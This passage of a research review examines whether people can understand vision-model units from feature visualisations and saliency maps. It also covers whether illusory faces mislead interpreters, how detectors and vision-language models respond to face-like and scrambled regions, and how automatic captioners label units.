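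People can also succeed by elimination. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants reported that when one photograph clearly resembled the weakly activating pictures, they chose the other. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. In the version of the task that uses dataset examples, they replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about what activates a unit.

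People should then have been right half the time if the task required knowing what the unit responds to. Instead, 62 people were right on 60.0% of trials for the network ResNet-50, and 46 people were right on 53.6% for ViT-B/32. An earlier study reported 83% and 80% for these networks with the real pictures. The strongly activating photographs therefore added about 23 percentage points to the new baseline for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the order of the two networks. Because this control used photographs, it doesn't show how much of the 82% for feature visualisations came from people answering by elimination.

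### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Supporters argue that feature visualisations separate the cause of an activation from things that merely accompany it. If so, people should be able to use them to predict how changing a photograph affects a unit. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tests this claim with a harder task.

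The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. They put one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants saw nine pictures illustrating what the unit responds to and chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. Someone who knew that the unit responded to dogs' eyes, for example, would choose the copy with the eyes uncovered.

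The participants were 323 people recruited through an online service that pays for small tasks, and two of the researchers. In the main comparison, groups of 50 people saw different kinds of pictures, or none, and each person made 18 choices. People who saw feature visualisations were right 68% of the time according to the abstract, or 67% according to the main text. The groups that saw dataset examples, a mixture of examples and visualisations, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch were right 66% or 67% of the time. People who saw no pictures were right 60% of the time, and only this group differed significantly from the rest.

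People who saw no pictures knew nothing about the unit, so they probably reached 60% by using ordinary assumptions about what matters in a photograph. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues calculated that always choosing the copy with its main object uncovered would give about 63%. Always choosing the copy whose covered area had less variation in colour and brightness, such as a patch of sky, would give about the same. People shown feature visualisations scored only four or five percentage points higher than these simple rules.

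The two researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores. Scores varied between units. People did well on one unit whose pictures all had a yellow and black pattern, but scored close to chance on many others. They also tended to do better when the two patches differed more in their effect on the unit.

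The main object in a portrait is the face, so a participant who follows the rule about main objects might leave the face uncovered and be right about a supposed face unit without having learned anything from the visualisation. To check for this, researchers would need to compare people who had seen the unit's picture with people who had not, as this experiment did for units in general.

The experiment tests the second step more strictly than choosing between two photographs does, because people had to predict which part of an image raises the activation. It does not test whether the network uses the unit in its decisions. A square patch that covers a dog's eye may also cover fur and part of the nose, so even a perfect score would not separate the effect of the eye from that of its surroundings.

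### Larger and newer models

These experiments used GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. Larger networks could be easier to interpret, because they have more units and might not need to combine unrelated features in one unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million adjustable numbers to ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

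The study used Borowski and colleagues' task with 767 randomly chosen units and more than 1,900 people, who gave over 130,000 answers, about 76,000 of which passed all the quality checks. People shown dataset examples were right roughly 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and two of the newest designs were harder. Feature visualisations were less helpful than dataset examples for every model tested with both. A version of ResNet-50 trained to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to its input had significantly more useful visualisations than the ordinary version, but dataset examples were still far better.

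More troublingly, accuracy with feature visualisations fell almost to chance when Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, taken from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. They tested this on two of the models. Photographs at that percentile still activate the unit more than about 99% of photographs do, so people learned very little from the visualisations about how the unit responds to most images. CLIP's East Africa unit likewise responds to one set of things at its highest activations and mostly to a different set at more common activation levels.

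Colin and colleagues studied more recent models and dropped the choice between two photographs, which had let participants answer by elimination. They tested features that were found with sparse autoencoders and mattered to the models' classifications. For each feature, participants saw a feature visualisation, nine dataset examples and heatmaps of where the feature was active in those examples. They then did one of two tasks, both of which test the second step. They either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, or described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

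The analysis covered 377 people and six models. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the typical click scored 86 for a model trained on labelled photographs and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of the same size. This is good evidence that people can locate many features in new photographs. However, participants saw all three kinds of picture together, so nobody can tell how much the visualisations contributed.

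Confidence was a poor guide to success, and people may find a feature easy to name without understanding it. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68, but that model came last for both click accuracy and agreement between people's descriptions. The averages for the other models ranged from 3.38 to 3.61, so the differences were small, and six models are too few for firm conclusions.

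More realistic visualisations, such as the VITAL pictures, might raise these scores, but Görgün and colleagues asked people only to name and match the pictures, not to predict activations for new photographs.

### Predicting a model from saliency maps

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reported one of the earlier experiments on whether people can tell from saliency maps what a model relies on. The researchers trained models on images with captions, so that a model could rely on either the picture or the caption. They knew approximately which mattered more to each model, and asked fifty people to judge this from saliency maps.

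Participants were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Their confidence was high about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment tested the third step directly, and people failed. It used only two kinds of saliency map and three classes of object, so it doesn't show that all maps fail. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right answer, the other led them to the wrong one, so a reader who saw only one could not have known whether to trust it.

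*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) compared groups of people online and found more mixed results. The maps helped people notice some of the features a network was sensitive to, but hardly helped them predict its output for new images. An engineer could therefore learn from a map that faces affect a network's output and still not know how it would classify a new portrait.

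*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people trained on five images with a model's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new ones. In one experiment, with 242 participants, some people saw real saliency maps during training, some saw none, and some saw control maps that marked whatever stands out in a photograph, whether or not the model used it. People who saw the control maps were worse at predicting the model than people who saw no maps.

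Faces are often among the most conspicuous things in a photograph, and a map that marked a face only for that reason might do the same kind of harm. This is a guess, because the researchers did not report results for faces separately.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of how saliency maps affect people's performance on tasks with images. Of the 47 that compared maps with no explanation, 26 found a benefit in at least one condition, 14 found harm and 33 found no effect. These counts add up to more than 47 because one study could report several results. They don't reflect the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical analyses.

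The benefits were most consistent when people were looking for faults or biases in a model, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with their classifier of doctors and nurses. But Müller describes interviews in which some professional developers stopped looking for faults after finding an apparent one in only a few examples. A developer who expected a model to rely on faces might stop after seeing a few maps with a bright patch over a face. Only about 6% of the reviewed studies tested AI experts, so there is little evidence on how often developers stop looking too early.

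### Trust and agreement with wrong outputs

Saliency maps can make people accept a model's mistakes. Müller cites several studies in which maps made people agree with a model more often without making them more accurate. In some, people copied the model's errors, and in one, medical experts found signs of disease in normal images. People also tend to assume a model is right when its map highlights an informative area. In a portrait, the face is the obvious informative area, so a map centred on it might make a wrong answer more believable.

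Two of the earlier studies listed by Borowski and colleagues used photographs of faces, but neither studied illusory faces. In Biessmann and Refiano's 2019 study, people sorted the photographs into two categories with the help of saliency maps, and were most confident with maps from guided backpropagation. That method can copy much of a photograph into the map, so people may have been confident partly because the face was clear. Their confidence may also have been justified, since the maps did help them with the task. In a 2020 study by Chu, Roy and Andreas, people estimated ages from photographs of faces. Explanations of a model's estimate did not help them, and faulty explanations did not reduce their trust.

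Researchers still use trust ratings to compare saliency maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision saw maps from three versions of a model. They rated whether each map contained enough information to understand the decision, and whether it made them trust the model's classification. These ratings measure how convincing the maps are, but they have no right answer, so they can't show whether the students understood the model or trusted it too much.

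*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study in which the question did have a right answer. Researchers showed 200 people heatmaps of photographs with at least two kinds of object, and asked which of two objects the model was focusing on. Participants did not see the text that specified what the model should look for. After each choice, the researchers revealed the right answer and asked how well the map had conveyed it. The choice tests whether people can tell from a map which part of an image a model is focusing on, which is part of the third step. The rating is less useful, because a map can seem clearer once the viewer knows what it was meant to show.

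Baer and colleagues also found that people who rated their understanding and the explanations more highly tended to predict the AI better when the highlighting was fully correct, but not when it was partly wrong. In practice, people rarely know how correct a map is, so they cannot tell whether their confidence reflects how well they can predict the AI.

The main result was that people predicted the AI less accurately when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so small errors may do little harm. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted the AI well above chance, so people can fail to understand a model even when the map is faithful.

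### No direct test with faces

None of these experiments compared face-like pictures with other pictures, and none measured how seeing a face in a unit's picture affected what people believed about the unit. Several recorded confidence but did not report it separately for faces. No published study appears to have tested directly whether illusory faces mislead readers of feature visualisations or saliency maps. Chen and colleagues studied a related subject, distinguishing resemblance to a face from being a face, but they tested vision models rather than people who interpret them.

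The closest evidence comes from Borowski and colleagues' notes on individual channels. Channels that everyone got right tended to have pictures with clear shapes or parts of objects, and one of the contrasts was between dogs and humans, so a recognisable face may sometimes help. In another channel, from a middle layer, eyes appeared both in the visualisations that activated it strongly and in those that activated it weakly. Someone who saw only the strongly activating set might have labelled the channel an eye detector. Eight of the ten people who saw both sets chose the right photograph. Borowski and colleagues suspected that small details, such as eyes or round, earth-coloured shapes, decided the answer. Ten answers per channel are too few to show whether the eyes misled anyone.

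Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel released the answers, confidence ratings and response times from their experiment, together with the pictures people saw. Researchers could ask independent viewers to mark which of the feature visualisations look like faces. If participants had been more confident about the units with face-like pictures but no more accurate, that would suggest that faces make people overconfident. The comparison would not be conclusive, because those units may also differ from the others in many other ways.

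A new experiment could avoid this problem by showing two groups of people different visualisations of the same unit, one that looks like a face and one that doesn't. Both would activate the unit about equally. Everyone would say what they thought the unit responded to, and choose between a portrait that activates it weakly and a photograph without a face that activates it strongly. If the group that saw the face-like picture chose the portrait more often, the face would have misled them.

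## Whether vision models respond to the same illusory faces

The evidence is mixed on whether vision models respond to face-like patterns as people do, and it depends on how the model was trained and what researchers ask it. If a network does respond as people do, a viewer's impression of a face in a unit's picture is a fair guide to how the network treats that picture, but otherwise the impression can mislead.

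### Face detectors miss most illusory faces

Hamilton and colleagues tested RetinaFace, a leading program for finding human faces in photographs, on their collection of illusory faces. They scored it by average precision, which is 100% for a perfect detector and falls when a detector misses faces or raises false alarms. They tested versions built on a small network (MobileNet) and a larger one (ResNet50), before and after further training.

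| Further training | MobileNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces (control) | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

The animal faces came from 334 species. According to Hamilton and colleagues, training on them closed about half of the gap between the control and the detector trained on illusory faces. That is right for ResNet50, but for MobileNet the gain was 6.9 of 24.1 points, or 29%. Training on blurred, foggy or otherwise degraded photographs helped less. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that people see illusory faces partly because our ancestors needed to spot animals. The experiment shows that training on animal faces can make a detector better at finding illusory ones, which makes the idea plausible but provides little evidence about evolution.

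Chen and colleagues found that RetinaFace detected a face in only 1.1% of the illusory faces. Its detections partly followed human judgement, with a rate of 1.5% for faces that were easy for people to spot and 0.2% for hard ones. Another detector, YOLOv8, detected a person in 8.6% of the illusory-face regions. But in a subset of 400 photographs, it detected a person about as often in a piece of background as in the illusory face, so the illusory faces probably had little effect on its detections.

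Models also miss animals that people see in clouds. Horovicz, Hel-Or and Moses (2026), in *Diamonds in the Sky*, cut 250 clouds out of photographs. Two recognition models, CLIP and OneFormer, detected no animals in any of them. But for one cloud, 60% of survey participants saw the sheep and horse that the researchers' method had predicted.

These results don't rule out internal responses to illusory faces. A face detector is trained to reject everything except real faces, but some of its units may still respond to an electrical outlet even when the detector outputs "no face".

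### How training changes the response

Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, examined the internal workings of five VGG16 networks. They trained the networks on different combinations of tasks, using photographs of 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. None of the training included illusory faces.

They then showed each network the 96 pictures that Wardle and colleagues had used in their brain recordings, a third of which were objects with illusory faces. For every pair of pictures, they measured how much the activations in a late layer differed, and how much the MEG recordings differed at each moment. If the network and the brain group the pictures the same way, these two sets of differences should be correlated.

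In a second test, they covered parts of the illusory faces to find which pixels made a network more likely to classify the picture as a face. The last column of the table below gives the share of pixels in the eye region that had this effect.

| Training task | Highest correlation with brain recordings | Eye region supporting "face" |
|---|---|---|
| Identify people and sort objects | 0.13 | 0.72 |
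| Sort objects | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Sort objects and detect faces | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Identify people | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Identify people and detect objects | 0.07 | 0.48 |

The networks that had learned to sort objects matched the brain recordings better. Also learning to identify people didn't improve the match, although Gupta and Dobs had expected it to. All the correlations are low, and they cover real faces and ordinary objects as well as illusory faces. Only a tiny part of the match came from illusory faces resembling real ones.

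The networks differed more clearly in how they used the eye-like features. Only the network trained both to identify people and to sort objects relied on these features to classify an illusory face as a face, as people seem to do. In the network trained only to sort objects, the eye region supported "object" more than "face" (0.56 against 0.42), while the mouth region supported "face". This comparison used 32 pictures and one network for each kind of training, so it needs repeating.

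Of these five networks, the one trained only to sort objects grouped illusory faces with real ones through most of its layers. It is the closest of the five to GoogLeNet, the source of many feature visualisations. If GoogLeNet behaves similarly, a viewer who sees a face in a picture may be right that the network treats it somewhat like a face, but would probably be wrong to assume that the eyes are the reason.

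"Pareidolia" can also mean something different when researchers apply it to networks. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave white noise to models trained without labels. The activations of DINOv2 and DINOv3 formed regular patterns, such as smooth waves across the image, that were largely the same whatever the noise. These patterns aren't faces, and they come from the model, since the noise has no such structure. Checking whether a shape in a map of these activations also appears for noise can help show whether it comes from the model or the image.

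### Six models and four versions of each picture

A model that calls an illusory face "human" may be responding to the arrangement of the features, to colours and textures, or to nothing in the picture at all. Chen and colleagues separated these possibilities by borrowing the scrambled-face test from neuroscience. They took 400 face-like regions that people had read as animals, cartoons, aliens or something else non-human, and made three controls for each:

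- a piece of background from the same photograph
- the region cut into an 8 by 8 grid of tiles and shuffled
- a plain patch of the region's average colour.

Six models sorted every picture into "human", "animal", "cartoon", "alien" or "other". LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM are vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. Two versions of CLIP chose the category description that best matched the image. The sixth model, a vision transformer (ViT), used no text and compared each picture with the average of the annotated examples in each category.

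The main version of the question described the categories as kinds of face, so "human" meant "a human face". The table gives the percentage of "human" answers.

| Model | Face-like region | Background | Scrambled | Average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
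| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

Judged by the first column alone, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL seem much alike. Chen and colleagues compare them using a difference,

Δ = P("human" | face-like region) − P("human" | control).

LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" more often with the face-like arrangement than with either control, and Qwen2-VL answered it less often. With the scrambled control, Δ is 59 − 25 = 34 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 (95% confidence interval about 28 to 40) and 51.2 − 59.0 = −7.8 points for Qwen2-VL (about −14 to −1). With the plain patch, Δ is 59 points for LLaVA-1.5 and −48.8 points for Qwen2-VL.

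The sign of Δ and its confidence interval matter more than its size, because Δ can't be larger than the percentage in the first column. SmolVLM's Δ is only about 4.5 points, but nearly all of its few "human" answers were for intact regions, and it called 93% of real faces human. Of the six models, it came closest to the annotators, who had read none of these 400 faces as human.

Qwen2-VL's answers seem to come from its language model. When Chen and colleagues asked it for a short description of each of 20 plain patches, it described a person every time. It gave the same kind of description when they supplied no image. LLaVA-1.5 described the patches as walls, and SmolVLM described them as solid colours.

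CLIP ViT-B/32 classified scrambled regions as "human" more often (86%) than photographs of real faces (71%). Strongly blurred regions, which have no tile edges, gave similar results, so the edges between tiles don't explain this. CLIP always picks the category that best matches the image, even if the match is poor, and the fifth category's description, "none of the above", gives an image almost nothing to match.

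### The same pictures with a different question

Chen and colleagues then changed only the wording of the prompt. When they gave LLaVA-1.5 the five category names without descriptions, it called 11% of the face-like regions and 12% of the plain patches human. When they told it that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns, the figures rose to 96% and 100%. It distinguished the regions from all three controls only with a wording between these two.

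A broader definition of "human" can explain why more of the face-like regions qualified, but not why every plain patch did.

Rewording had the opposite effect on CLIP. Chen and colleagues gave each category four descriptions, and described "other" as concrete things such as household objects without a face. Both versions of CLIP then labelled the intact regions "human" more often than any of the three controls. ViT-B/32 did so for 36% of intact regions, 22% of scrambled ones and none of the plain patches. This preference reversed in ViT-L/14 with a different kind of scrambling, which keeps an image's mix of coarse and fine detail but destroys its shapes. The model labelled 58% of these scrambled regions "human", compared with 36% of the intact ones.

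The three vision-language models are small by current standards, and larger ones may do better with plain patches. But size alone may not stop models from describing things that aren't there. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that frontier models readily produced detailed descriptions of images they hadn't been given. The models did much worse on image questions when explicitly told to guess than when the prompt implied there was an image.

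### What a "face" label needs

Researchers can also calculate Δ for units. For example, two hypothetical units might each be strongly active for 70% of portraits, so portraits alone would not distinguish them. If the first is also strongly active for 65% of scrambled portraits, its Δ is only 5 points, and "skin texture" or "eye-like spots" may be a better label than "face". If the second is strongly active for 10% of scrambled portraits, its Δ is 60 points, and its activity clearly depends on the arrangement.

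Tile size also matters, because large tiles can leave a whole eye intact, and a unit that responds to single eyes would then stay active. This may be why LLaVA-1.5 labelled a quarter of the scrambled regions as human, though nobody has tested that. Comparing several tile sizes would help to show whether a unit needs one eye, a pair of eyes or a whole face to become active.

### Models that caption units

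Because labelling units by hand is slow, researchers increasingly use other models to do it. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes several methods. Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to write a description from a unit's dataset examples. MAIA can also generate or edit images before producing its description.

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) used automatic captions to look for face units. The researchers applied a captioning system called MILAN to 12 models trained on photographs with blurred faces, and to the same designs trained on ordinary photographs. They inspected every unit whose caption mentioned a face, head, nose, eyes or mouth, and found 213 face-selective units in the ordinary models and 142 in those trained on blurred faces. Inspecting the units guards against false "face" captions, but the researchers would have missed any face unit with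 some other caption. MILAN also made errors, such as captioning a unit "athletes" when a person had described the highlighted regions as the crowd.

Newer captioners make similar mistakes. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of captioning features found with sparse autoencoders. In the usual method, researchers show a vision-language model a feature's dataset examples. In steering, they give the model a blank white image, add the feature to its internal activations and ask what it sees.

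The researchers examined the 300 features for which steering had the greatest advantage over the usual method in matching the parts of photographs where the feature was active. For the model InternVL3, the usual method produced a caption about an animal for 125 of these features (41.7%) where steering produced one about a background. For example, one feature was captioned as dense branches with berries by steering, but as a bird on a branch by the usual method. Hiding the inactive parts of the photographs reduced the number of such features to 19. The 41.7% isn't an error rate for features in general, because the researchers chose the cases where the methods differed most.

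A captioner could make the same mistake with faces, for example by writing "face" for a unit that responds to collars or hair, because the photographs that activate it are portraits. Steering would avoid that problem, but a captioner might write "person" by default when a feature is too weak to change its answer. Qwen2-VL, for example, described a person when Chen and colleagues showed it a plain white image. Ferrando and colleagues used other models and got much worse captions when they added the wrong features, so their captions must have depended at least partly on the features.

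None of these studies measured how often captioners wrongly report faces. The idea that captioners add face errors of their own is therefore an inference from the findings that captioners make mistakes about units and that some vision-language models answer "human" when there is no face. Researchers could test it by giving a captioner scrambled and plain versions of the pictures it is normally given, with several wordings of the question, and counting the captions that mention a face.

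More generally, captions can be poor even when they sound plausible. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scored captions by how well they predicted a unit's activations. For units that respond to images, captions based on the most strongly activating examples scored 0.160, only slightly better than the 0.140 for captions based on random examples.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks a unit's caption by generating new pictures from it and measuring how many activate the unit strongly. For one unit, the photographs had suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", but only 26% of the beard pictures activated it, compared with 98% of the coat pictures. In one layer of ResNet-50, captions from earlier methods had average rates of 45% to 58%, while those from the new method reached about 86%. Some of that gain is expected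 because the method discards captions that fail the check.

If a unit responds to eyes but is wrongly captioned "face", the check would probably miss the error unless researchers also tested scrambled versions of the generated pictures.
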